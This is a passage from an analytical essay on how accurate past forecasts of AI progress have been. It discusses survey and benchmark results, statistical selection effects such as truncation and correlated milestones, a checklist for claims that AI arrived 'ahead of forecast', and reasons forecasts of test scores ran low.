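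About a third of the participants also gave ranges that they considered 80% likely to contain the result. These ranges contained the result 70% to 87% of the time for the five benchmarks, 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. The average across all seven questions was 77%, close to the intended 80%, but the revenue ranges were too narrow. Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

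### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, is the closest thing to a continuing record. The institute has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025, and reached the eighth round in April and May 2026. Most of the questions run to 2030 or 2040, so the panel's score so far depends on a few early results. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, collected several of these in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He included his own forecasts, which he calls rushed.

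| Question | Panel or typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | not given | 5.7% |
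| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion, for all leading companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Two of these results differ from figures the institute has used. The institute put the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems at 33%, so Todd may be using a later result or different conditions. It also put the task length in April 2026 at 1.5 hours, not 3. That difference is probably due to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose result METR didn't publish until May. The forecasts look too low with either set of numbers, but the size of the error on the programming benchmark differs a good deal between them.

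Results are within the ranges Todd gave for three of his five formal forecasts. The other two forecasts, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. He also revisited his March 2025 article, for which critics had accused him of believing company hype. He judges about three of its informal predictions for the end of 2026 to be on track and three or four to be too slow.

He also judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what a chief executive expects in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. The rule covers only leaders of AI companies over about a year and a half, and it would have been a poor guide to Musk's 2022 promise of self-driving Teslas.

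Because Todd wrote in October, his results are biased toward finding that forecasts were too low. Progress can prove a December forecast too low months early, but nobody can show that one is too high until December is over. For example, he suspects his own revenue forecast was too optimistic, but can't yet count it as a miss. He also chose which forecasts to discuss and graded himself, though he is unlikely to have been flattering himself, since he concluded that he had underestimated the pace of progress.

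The result for mathematics doesn't depend on that choice of date. Todd reports that in the ESPAI of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054, compared with 2050 in the 2023 survey's combined forecast. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but there is no sign that researchers had brought this date closer, even though their forecast date for HLMI was now five years earlier. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

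Medians also hide how much the panel disagreed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030. A score of 33% is already more than half of that. The institute runs the panel partly so that it can see what else these people believe if they also turn out to be right about other benchmarks.

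Not all of the panel's questions will give a usable score. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected to the question that offers three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. Respondents who expect less progress than the slow scenario describes cannot say so, so the answers will look more optimistic than the respondents are. The benchmark questions don't have this problem, because participants can enter any number.

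### Where the bias was steady, faded or reversed

The next table arranges the results by when they came due.

| Kind of question | By mid-2023 | 2024 to mid-2025 | End of 2025 | 2026, to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low (Metaculus tournament) | Too low (XPT) | Two close, two too low, one too high (AI Digest) | Too low (LEAP) |
| Tasks and events | Slightly too soon (Metaculus, to July 2021), about right (2016 ESPAI) | Olympiad gold expected far too late (XPT) | Changes in OpenAI's risk ratings: one of three thought unlikely, but all happened (AI Digest) | Long-standing mathematics problem expected far too late (2024 ESPAI) |
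| Computing power and paper counts | Too high (Metaculus tournament) | no results | no results | no results |
| Economic indicators and revenue | Slightly too high, within chance (Metaculus tournament) | no results | Far too low (AI Digest) | Too low (LEAP superforecasters) |
| Wider effects on society | no results | no results | Public concern too high (AI Digest) | Little effect on GDP or jobs, as most expected (Todd) |

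The most consistent bias was on benchmarks, where forecasts were too low overall in all four periods. The groups included paid forecasters, superforecasters, academics and enthusiasts. Forecasts about a year ahead did improve. The AI Digest's participants came much closer than Hypermind's had in 2021, and Metaculus users had already done fairly well on MATH and MMLU for 2023. The improvement may show that forecasters learned, but it may also reflect who answered, since people who expect HLMI within five years will predict higher scores than a panel of experts and superforecasters would. LEAP's forecasts for 2026, most of them made more than a year ahead, were too low again.

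No group has answered the same questions every year, so the changes in the table could reflect shifts in forecasters' judgement or differences in who was asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy. Those records would make it possible to tell the two explanations apart within a few years.

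For tasks and events, the direction of the error reversed. Metaculus users expected slightly too much progress in the years to 2021, while later forecasters expected far too little from AI in mathematics. But the early questions were mostly about the next few months, and the later ones were about the next several years or decades, so the same person could easily have made both errors.

The reversal on economic questions is sharper. It is also harder to explain by how far ahead the forecasts looked, because both the revenue forecasts and many of those in the Metaculus tournament looked no more than about two years ahead. However, the tournament's economic questions were about the share prices of large technology companies, which respond to interest rates and much else besides AI. The later revenue forecasts covered sales by a few AI companies that had hardly any revenue when the tournament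 began.

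## How selection can make forecasts look too slow

Most pooled results since mid-2023 suggest that forecasters underestimated AI. Anyone assessing the forecasts has to rule out *selection effects* before accepting that. These are distortions that arise when the cases people look at are not typical. Several can make good forecasts of AI look too slow, and a few can make them look too fast.

### Truncation

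Suppose that a perfectly calibrated group forecasts the dates of 20 milestones. Each milestone has the same chance of happening every year until it happens, and its median date is ten years away. The chance that it happens within *t* years is then

$$F(t)=1-2^{-t/10}$$

After four years this comes to about 24%, so roughly five of the 20 milestones will have happened. All five will have come before their median dates, because none of those dates has arrived yet. Anyone who checks only the completed milestones will conclude that the group's forecasts were all too slow, by about eight years on average, even though they were exactly right.

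The distortion shrinks as the years pass:

| Years since the forecast | Expected number completed, of 20 | Completed before the median date | Average gap from the median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 | all | 8.1 years early |
| 10 | 10 | all | 5.6 years early |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 2.2 years early |
| 40 | 18.8 | 10 | 1.8 years late |

The right test compares the number of milestones that happened with the number expected by then. After four years the expected number is 4.8. If the milestones are independent, the standard deviation is √(20 × 0.242 × 0.758), or about 1.9. Five completed milestones are therefore no evidence that the group's forecasts were too slow. Nine or more would be evidence of that, because a calibrated group would see that many only about 3% of the time.

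Whether Metaculus' early forecasts of AI dates look too slow depends on the test. By July 2021, seven of the 41 questions had resolved, and users had expected at least that many to resolve by then. But six of the seven resolved earlier than the median forecast, which looks like a strong bias towards slowness if only resolved questions are counted.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecasts looked too low whenever Lehmann checked them before all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann then looked for the same effect in 2,018 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines still to come, and they were in the data only because the event had already happened. Including these 35 made events look 1.47 percentage points more frequent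 for a given forecast.

His remedy is to drop every question whose deadline is still ahead, even if the answer is known. This changes the result for the 2016 ESPAI considerably. Alexander counted six tasks that AI had achieved earlier than the 2016 median and six that were late. All six early tasks had a median of 2026, three years after he was writing. Eleven tasks had medians of 2023 or earlier. By his dates, AI had done only two of them by the median year and three more within about a year after it, so the researchers look too optimistic on those eleven tasks.

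But dropping questions loses information, and the tasks with early median dates included several games that laboratories later neglected. Where the forecaster gave a full probability curve, it's better to keep every task and compare the number achieved with the number expected. Levermore did this and found that ten tasks had been achieved, against about nine expected.

A related mistake is to sort events by how long they took. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) points out that if an analyst separates events that happened within a year from slower ones, the first group will contain the surprisingly early events and the second the surprisingly late ones. The analyst might conclude that forecasts are too slow for the near future and too fast for the distant future, even if every forecast was sound. Sorting by each forecasting question's deadline avoids this.

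The worked example favors the forecasters by assuming a constant yearly chance, which puts a lot of probability on the first few years. People who think a milestone depends on several earlier advances will put little there. Suppose the 20 forecasts had the same ten-year median but followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years. Only 1.3 milestones should then happen within four years. Five would have a probability of about 1%, and would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too slow. Someone who knows only the median can't tell which of these distributions a forecaster had in mind.

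The XPT superforecasters' median date for olympiad gold, for example, was 2035, according to second-hand accounts. If that is right, a constant yearly chance would imply a probability of about 14% by July 2025, but the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Truncation can explain much of the ten-year gap between the median and the event, but not such a low probability for the early years.

Truncation does more to weaken the evidence from the milestone in research mathematics. In 2023, ESPAI respondents' median forecast for AI solving a long-standing problem was 27 years, and AI arguably did it in three. If the chance is the same every year, an event with a 27-year median has about a 7% chance of happening within three years. The task was also one of 39 in the survey, and people are discussing it because it happened. Comparing how many of the 39 tasks AI can now do with the number that respondents' curves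 implied would be a much better test of whether the forecasts were too slow than a 24-year error on one task.

### Correlated milestones

The standard deviation of 1.9 depends on the milestones being independent. If each pair has a correlation *ρ*, the standard deviation for *n* milestones, each with probability *p*, becomes

$$\text{SD}=\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

If the correlation between milestones is 0.3, the standard deviation of the number completed by the fourth year rises from 1.9 to about 5. Given that one milestone has happened by then, the chance that any other has too is 47% rather than 24%. In a standard model of correlated events (the beta-binomial), a calibrated group would see nine or more completed milestones about 22% of the time, compared with 3% if the milestones were independent.

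Twenty milestones with this correlation carry about as much information as three independent ones, and even an unlimited number would carry only as much as 3.3. A list of 50 milestones that arrived early can therefore be much weaker evidence than its length suggests.

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but AI abilities tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and finds a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation is nearly as high between subjects (0.68) as within them (0.79), so a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single number per model nearly reproduces its scores on 39 benchmarks.

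Some of the agreement between benchmarks is trivial, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges that this raises correlations measured over a long period. But *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds a similar pattern among frontier models at a single point in time, with one underlying factor accounting for 79.4% of the variation in scores.

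These correlations are between scores, but the calculation needs correlations between forecast errors. If forecasters correctly predicted the general rise in ability, their remaining errors would be only weakly correlated. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median forecast was too high on software repairs and too low on cybersecurity, which would be odd if a single surprise explained all the errors.

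Correlation widens the range of outcomes in both directions, so it does not make early milestones more likely than late ones. In the same model, a calibrated group would see none of the 20 milestones in four years about 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% if the milestones were independent. The practical response is to group milestones by cause and period and count each group roughly once. Benchmark forecasts were too low overall in all four periods with pooled results. If each period counts as one independent observation, that would happen by chance one time in 16. The evidence is slightly weaker than this suggests, because the periods share some of the same advances in training.

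### Choice of question

People tend to write benchmarks for abilities they expect AI to gain fairly soon, because a test is of little use if every system scores zero on it for decades. MATH, which looked out of reach at first, is a partial exception. Laboratories then work on the benchmarks that become popular. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a new model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. Neglected tests, such as Angry Birds, get few new results.

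A set of benchmark questions is therefore a poor sample of everything AI might do, but this doesn't explain why forecasts of benchmark scores were too low. The forecasters knew which benchmark they were forecasting, and a calibrated forecaster would have allowed for the effort laboratories were likely to put into it. Some participants in the 2025 survey allowed for this on SWE-bench Verified, and the median forecast was too high.

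The choice of questions matters when someone generalises from benchmarks to AI as a whole. One check is to compare the same forecasters' errors on benchmarks with their errors on other things. Prieto did this and found that they underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other things, which supports a claim about benchmarks rather than about AI as a whole. An index of many tests helps a little. Epoch AI tries to collect diverse benchmarks for its Capabilities Index and gives the harder ones more influence, but the index can't reflect an ability that no benchmark tests.

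### Choice of example and of forecaster

If a group gives each of 100 events a 10% chance, and ten of them happen, the group is perfectly calibrated. A writer who looks only at those ten can truthfully report that the group thought each of them unlikely. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome always creates this bias, and recommends grouping them by the probability they gave instead, then checking, for example, whether about a tenth of the events given about a 10% chance happened. Forecasters who know that people will judge them only on surprises also have a reason to exaggerate the chance of surprises.

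To judge the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the olympiad gold in this way, we would want to know how often the events they gave a 1% to 5% chance happened. But most such questions in the XPT had nothing to do with AI, so the superforecasters could have done well on the whole group and still done poorly on the AI questions.

Accurate forecasts and mixed results get much less attention than a gold medal that arrived ten years earlier than forecast. Prieto also looked at an earlier Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020, in which leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered questions about AI. He found no evidence of bias on the 34 questions that had resolved. Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of 421 in a survey of forecasts for 2025, reported on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, which she called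 the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

The choice of forecaster can matter as much as the choice of event. Suppose six groups forecast the same milestone, and their medians scatter around the true date with a standard deviation of three years. The six are right on average, but the slowest will typically be nearly four years too late. Comparing each event only with the slowest forecast will therefore almost always make AI progress look faster than expected.

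In Alexander's results, for example, the 2016 ESPAI forecasts looked balanced and the 2022 ones looked far too slow, although he used the same tasks and achievement dates for both. Similarly, AI companies' revenue in 2025 was far above the AI Digest survey's median forecast, but only slightly above the figure in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*.

Todd argues that almost everyone underestimated recent progress, but he is fairly open about the exceptions. He reports that events overall had moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so that well-known forecast was somewhat too fast. Its revenue forecast, however, was too low. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. An aggressive forecast that proves too low is much stronger evidence that people underestimated progress than a cautious one that does.

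### Loose resolution

A milestone can also look early because the judge accepted weak evidence for it, such as a developer's own score or a test whose answers may have been in the training data, or relaxed the criteria afterwards. The State of AI Report, which grades its own yearly predictions, had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. It graded this prediction a hit when Kimi K3 took first place on a leaderboard for web development. The prediction's wording allows that grade, and the report notes that the lead was on one task only, but a reader who sees only the word "hit" will probably assume a broader lead.

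Todd counts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as a milestone, though he acknowledges that validating it could take several years. If mathematicians reject the proof, the milestone's date will change, but his article will already have added to the impression that AI reached milestones earlier than forecast.

Small decisions about how to resolve questions can affect the results of even careful surveys. After Epoch AI published its account of the 2025 forecasts, it revised the result for OSWorld from 66.3% to 72.6%, which raised measured progress from about 1.2 to 1.35 times the forecast amount. The survey's median forecast also gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, the category OpenAI later dropped. Counting that question as a "no" would improve the Brier score for the risk forecasts from 0.26 to 0.23.

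To check for loose resolution, a judge can recalculate the error with the strictest reasonable criteria and see whether AI repeats the result on new problems. OpenAI repeated its programming gold in a live contest, so that milestone passes the second check, but stricter criteria still remove most of its error. They hardly change the date of the olympiad mathematics gold. Loose resolution can therefore create or remove an error of a few months, but it can't explain an error of five or ten years unless the milestone did not really happen.

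### Selection in the other direction

A person who wants to show that AI is overhyped can choose examples just as easily. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, tracks the "loudest" public predictions. By early September, five of its 11 predictions had come due, and only the one about olympiad gold had proved correct. The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year.

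jessicata graded 11 predictions about 2025, and eight of them expected more progress than there was. Only one expected too little, and it was her own, about whether AI would still fail at a particular word puzzle or something similar. She prefers near-term predictions because she can grade them sooner, which favours bold forecasters.

Both lists also include Amodei's forecast about code and Musk's about AI smarter than any human, so they are not independent evidence that forecasters are too optimistic. How accurate the executives look also depends on how much delay one allows. Forecasts that, by Todd's rule of thumb, come true within a year after the deadline count as wrong on a list that scores them at the deadline.

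Late milestones also get repeated more in arguments, because a sceptic can point to one every year until it happens, while an early milestone is news only once. Driverless cars have been a standard example for years, and Angry Birds is now a running joke. Alexander complains that people on each side see bias only in the other side's forecasts, then use the uncertainty to move the date in the direction they already favoured.

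Scoring can also push forecasts earlier. Lehmann notes that if an event has no fixed date, forecasters who expect it soon get their points sooner if they are right. Those who care most about their near-term score therefore have a reason to exaggerate the chance of an early date. If this affected Metaculus' AI questions, users actually expected later dates than the published medians, and early milestones surprised them more than the record shows.

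### Questions set in advance

Some forecasts, however, were never open to the worst kinds of selection. In 2022 the XPT's organisers asked participants to forecast the best benchmark scores in 2024. Those questions would have answers in 2024 whether progress was fast or slow, so truncation does not affect them. The Forecasting Research Institute then reported on all 38 questions that had resolved, including the climate questions on which participants expected too much. The three benchmark questions therefore could not have been picked for their results, and AI scored higher than both groups' median forecasts on all three.

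The olympiad question is weaker evidence than the benchmark questions, although people often cite them together. Forecasters had to predict a year, and the question counts as resolved because the event happened. Other questions about dates, such as when the first advanced AI will appear, are still open. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that the olympiad event would happen as early as it did. If a calibrated group answered five such questions, it would have about an 11% chance of seeing at least one event happen that early relative to its forecast. That is still fairly surprising, but much less so than an event with a 2.3% chance.

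Asking people how likely an event is by a fixed date can also make their forecasts slower, as it did in the ESPAI. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same effect among paid online workers. This could have lowered some estimates of the probability that an event would happen by a deadline, but it doesn't apply to forecasts of benchmark scores, where people estimated the score instead of a probability.

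A fixed date also doesn't make the results independent or the benchmarks representative. People who forecast benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated them, especially two or more years ahead. That is a narrower claim than "AI keeps beating forecasts", and it rests on a few independent surprises. Forecasts in the AI Digest survey, which also set its questions in advance, had much smaller errors on benchmarks.

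A general tendency to expect too little change probably doesn't explain the XPT's errors on AI. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* examined predictions on many subjects from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people record their own forecasts. Users of both sites tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen, which is the opposite of the XPT's errors on AI.

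### A checklist for "ahead of forecast" claims

1. **Find the original forecast.** Note its date, its exact wording and who made it. If nobody made a forecast before the event, the claim is only about how people felt afterwards.
2. **Look past the median.** Find out how much probability the forecaster put on the actual date or anything earlier. A milestone ten years before the median may have had a 2% chance or a 15% chance.
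3. **Get the whole list.** Include the milestones that have not happened, and work out how many should have happened by now. Compare that number with the actual count.
4. **Count causes as well as milestones.** Five records that followed from the same advance in training are close to one surprise.
5. **Check what kind of question it was.** An error on a benchmark that laboratories were trying to beat says little about tasks that nobody was working on.
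6. **Look up other forecasts of the same event.** If only the slowest group was badly wrong, the claim is about that group.
7. **Apply the strictest reasonable criteria.** See whether the milestone still counts, and how much of the error is left.
8. **Run the same checks on the opposite claim.** A list of failed predictions by executives needs the same scrutiny as a list of early milestones.

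## Why forecasts of test scores were too slow

The XPT's organisers set their benchmark questions in advance, so selective reporting can't explain why the forecasts were too low. Whether forecasters should now raise their forecasts to compensate depends on what caused the error. A habit of doubting steep trends is likely to cause the same error again, whereas errors caused by an awkward website will stop once people no longer use it.

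### Were the forecasters just bad?

Steinhardt considered why the forecasts were too slow when he reviewed the first results of his Hypermind contest in 2022. Spread over four years and 60 to 70 participants, the prize money came to about $20 per person per forecast. The website capped how wide a forecast could be, and the participants may have been better at geopolitics than at machine learning. In a comment on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, a participant suggested that the site's display of each benchmark's current score probably drew people who knew little about AI towards low numbers.

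The forecast he bought from Samotsvety suggests that these problems were not the main cause. He chose the group for its forecasting record and its interest in AI and paid it a high hourly rate, but it also underestimated progress on MATH.

Knowing more about the field would not have been enough either. Steinhardt's group had built the MATH benchmark, yet he expected slower progress than Hypermind's forecasters did. Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* concludes that the progress of 2022 and 2023 surprised both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters. Effort may have mattered more than expertise. Steinhardt had based his low opinion of researchers' forecasts on hallway conversations, but the XPT's experts, who had to write down probabilities and could earn some money, did better than the superforecasters.

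Even without foreseeing Minerva, forecasters in 2021 could have noticed how little anyone knew about MATH. One reader of Steinhardt's review pointed out that researchers had published results for only a couple of models. Scores on new benchmarks can also rise quickly. The best score on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader thought forecasters should have given even a MATH score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted to having the benefit of hindsight.

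### The forecasters' own reasons

Each XPT team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and Hadshar, working with the organisers, collected the arguments about advanced AI and computing power. These show how participants in 2022 thought about AI progress, though they don't directly explain the forecasts for MATH and MMLU.

Several teams gave weight to the poor record of earlier AI predictions, such as those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. One team cited an analysis of resolved questions as evidence that Metaculus users had also been too optimistic. This was apparently the July 2021 analysis, which covered mostly short-term questions and so was weak evidence about AI progress over two years or more. Other participants thought that AI would need a new breakthrough, that spending could not keep growing so fast, or that most human activity left no digital record for a model to learn from.

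The teams also knew the argument for faster progress. One noted that researchers had recently been reaching milestones faster than expected. Another warned that most of its own members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". A third said its members disagreed because they relied on different evidence. Those who expected advanced AI soon extrapolated from the past year or two, while the others looked back over about 75 years of AI research and the optimistic predictions that had failed. For benchmark scores, extrapolating from the recent trend proved more accurate.

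The reasons participants gave in the AI Digest's survey are more useful because they concern particular tests. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that people had shared. Forecasts for Cybench were low partly because people ignored the trend in scores and partly because they expected laboratories not to disclose high ones. On OSWorld, the cautious forecasters thought a model would have to interpret pictures of the screen, which language models did badly, but a model can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. If a test doesn't fully require the ability it is supposed to measure, people who forecast that ability will expect too low a score.

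Forecasters who knew the reasons to expect fast progress also sometimes predicted too much. They forecast a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, arguing that the tasks suited the new reasoning models, that laboratories were working to raise this score, and that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thought these were good arguments and was puzzled that the score stopped at about 81%, since it believed that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 probably explains the gap. It found faulty tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems it checked, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that had not seen the answers could hardly have scored much above 84%, so the forecasters may have misjudged the benchmark rather than AI progress.

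### New methods

Language models make fewer mistakes on mathematics when they write out their working before answering, because they can solve a problem in small steps. Hypermind's forecasters could not have known in 2021 how much this would help, because the MATH results available to them came from models that predated the later versions of the technique. The XPT's participants could have known, because Minerva had combined step-by-step reasoning with training on mathematical text months before their forecasts closed.

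Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast is a good test of what an informed person could foresee, because he listed the ways the MATH score might rise. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he estimated how much each had contributed by June 2023. His estimates are partly guesses, since OpenAI had said little about how it trained GPT-4.

| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 (points) | Estimated contribution (points) |
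|---|---|---|
| Better choice among many answers | 8, perhaps up to 25 | 0 (about 10 if the rules had allowed it) |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| Larger model | about 2, if anyone built one | 5 |
| Better balance of model size and training data | 4, but unlikely to happen | 4 |
| More general training data | overlooked | 2 |
| More mathematical training data | 5 | −1 |

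Most of the 18 points came from improvements he had listed, and about 11 came from model size and data alone. On MMLU, GPT-4 set the record without any improvement in step-by-step prompting, and he credits nearly all of the gain to scale. An informed forecaster could therefore have predicted most of the rise to the 2023 scores by adding up the gains from methods already published.

The eight points for reasoning came from a training step that the model's developers thought unimportant. They had GPT-4 write solutions to practice problems, kept the ones that reached the right answer and trained the model on those. They only wanted solutions in a consistent format. But another team had used a similar technique in 2022 to raise a model's score on school word problems from 74% to 82%, and Steinhardt suspects that it helped this model too.

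Reinforcement learning takes this idea further. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. DeepMind had used reinforcement learning for years in games, where the rules determine who has won, so a forecaster in 2022 could have thought it might work on mathematics. But outsiders could not easily judge how large the gains would be until OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. These gains came too late to explain why forecasts for 2022 and 2023 were too low, but they probably contributed to the error on olympiad gold. In *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata says that reasoning models were a large part of what she had underestimated.

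The benefit of using more computation per answer was easier to foresee. By mid-2022, Minerva and AlphaCode were already generating many answers to each problem. Benchmarks rarely limit spending per answer, so the best score depends partly on how much a laboratory is willing to pay. But forecasters in 2022 could not see how well laboratories would train models to reason at length, rather than just sample many short attempts.

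### Spending

The XPT's participants also forecast how much computing for the largest AI experiment would cost. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million by the end of 2024. An estimate published in 2023 already put the most expensive training run above that. Their longer-range forecasts implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years, bringing the largest run to about $300 million in 2050. Analysis available at the time suggested that the largest runs had been doubling roughly every six months.

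Many participants multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Cotra had instead estimated how much companies would pay for a model that could transform the economy, and arrived at $1 billion for 2025, although in 2022 she lowered the chance of a run that expensive. Some XPT participants argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million, that companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. Experts began with much higher figures than superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, which probably made their forecasts on this question less accurate.

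Forecasters could have known the trend in spending, but as *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* points out, nobody outside OpenAI knew in October 2022 how much the company was spending on GPT-4. That excuses part of the error for 2024, but not the forecast of very slow growth over the following 26 years. To justify that forecast, participants would have needed a reason to think the trend was about to break.

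Errors in forecasting the price of computing power are a less convincing cause. XPT superforecasters expected too little computation per dollar, and Hadshar found that some had used data so old that they predicted future prices higher than current ones. But forecasters in the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed expected hardware to improve faster than it did.

### Intervals that were too narrow

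Some forecasters were overconfident, whether their forecasts were high or low. Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, and analysed their answers in *AI forecasting retrospective*. He asked for ranges that they thought were 90% likely to contain the answer. One question was about the share of entrants that the best AI system on the market would beat in a major programming contest. The readers' ranges were so narrow, and so far apart, that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them, although any reader could have been certain of being right by answering "0 to 100%".

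Carlini found the same pattern throughout the survey, so he could call his readers overconfident two years before the first answers were due. His criticism covers both people who think AI will soon put everyone out of work and people who think it is a fad. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, ranges that should contain 90% of results but contain only half are about 40% as wide as they should be. If the forecaster has no bias, a quarter of results would then fall above the range and a quarter below, instead of 5% on each side.

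Overconfidence can therefore make an ordinary error look like a shock, but it doesn't explain why most of the errors on benchmarks were in the same direction. Part of the reason is that a record score can't fall. In 2021 the best MATH score was 6.9% and the median forecast for the next June was 12.7%, so the forecast could be at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. Average errors in percentage points therefore exaggerate how slow the forecasts were. Percentiles don't have this problem, and by that measure the XPT's forecasts were still too low.

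Forecasters can also avoid giving ranges that are too narrow. In the AI Digest's survey, the ranges were on average about as wide as they should have been, although only a minority of participants gave ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones. Practice probably helps. For the 2024 MATH score, Steinhardt's median was almost the same as that of the XPT's experts, but he gave a higher probability to a very high score, which he attributes to having practised calibration more.

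### Tasks that a computer can check

Most of the newer methods need a quick, easy way to tell good answers from bad ones. A laboratory can have a model attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times and use a program to mark the results. A robot learning to fold shirts has to practise in real time, and someone may have to reset the laundry after each failure. Nobody can tell whether an AI has planned a wedding well until months later, and the guests may disagree about how well it went.

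The XPT team that worried about missing training data was therefore largely right about laundry. It was wrong about mathematics because a model can produce its own training data by solving problems when a program can check the answers. Even tests of practical work tend to favour tasks that a program can check. Epoch AI notes that the problems in RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research, give clear feedback and rarely require a model to do several things at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks in parallel.

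This explanation is incomplete, because larger models trained on more data also got better at translation and essays, which no program can mark reliably. No program could mark the 2025 olympiad proofs either, and OpenAI designed its training methods for work like this. If such methods spread, forecasts of open-ended work could be too slow for the same reason as forecasts of mathematics.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict, but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey mostly supports him, except possibly on AI companies' revenue. Participants also extrapolated revenue, but from growth rates that were too low.

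### Have forecasters learned?

By 2025 the typical one-year forecast was fairly good. Scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest's survey rose about 1.2 times as much as the median forecasts implied. Raising every participant's expected gain by a fifth would not have helped, though. The medians would have been closer on Cybench and OSWorld but further off on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, and the average error on the four benchmarks scored in percentages would have stayed at about ten points.

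LEAP's forecasts for 2026 were again too low, by a wide margin on FrontierMath and on hard programming problems, even though its forecasters could read about every earlier mistake. Similarly, the XPT's participants in 2022 had seen the first Hypermind results and still underestimated all three benchmarks.

Forecasters may have learned to follow a trend without learning to allow for methods that don't exist yet. Steinhardt's table suggests that over one year, laboratories mostly improve on techniques that are already public. Over two years or more, something like o1 has time to appear. Most of LEAP's 2026 forecasts were for dates more than a year away and the AI Digest's were not, which fits this explanation, although the two groups of participants also differed.

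Forecasters also react strongly to the latest news. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had thought *AI 2027* too fast, expecting research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow AI down. A year later it described many of the scenario's predictions as "scarily close" to reality. It reports that three of the scenario's authors moved towards its more cautious position during 2025, and that two of them moved back in early 2026. The AI Digest's participants predicted FrontierMath scores that were too low before OpenAI announced o3's score and too high afterwards.

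The causes most likely to persist are new training methods and results that laboratories have not yet announced. Both affect the upper end of a forecast more than its middle. For a test that laboratories are trying to beat, they are a reason to give more probability to very high scores two or more years ahead, but a much weaker reason to raise next year's median. They provide little evidence about progress on tasks whose results no program can check.

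## How far the record should move forecasts of transformative AI

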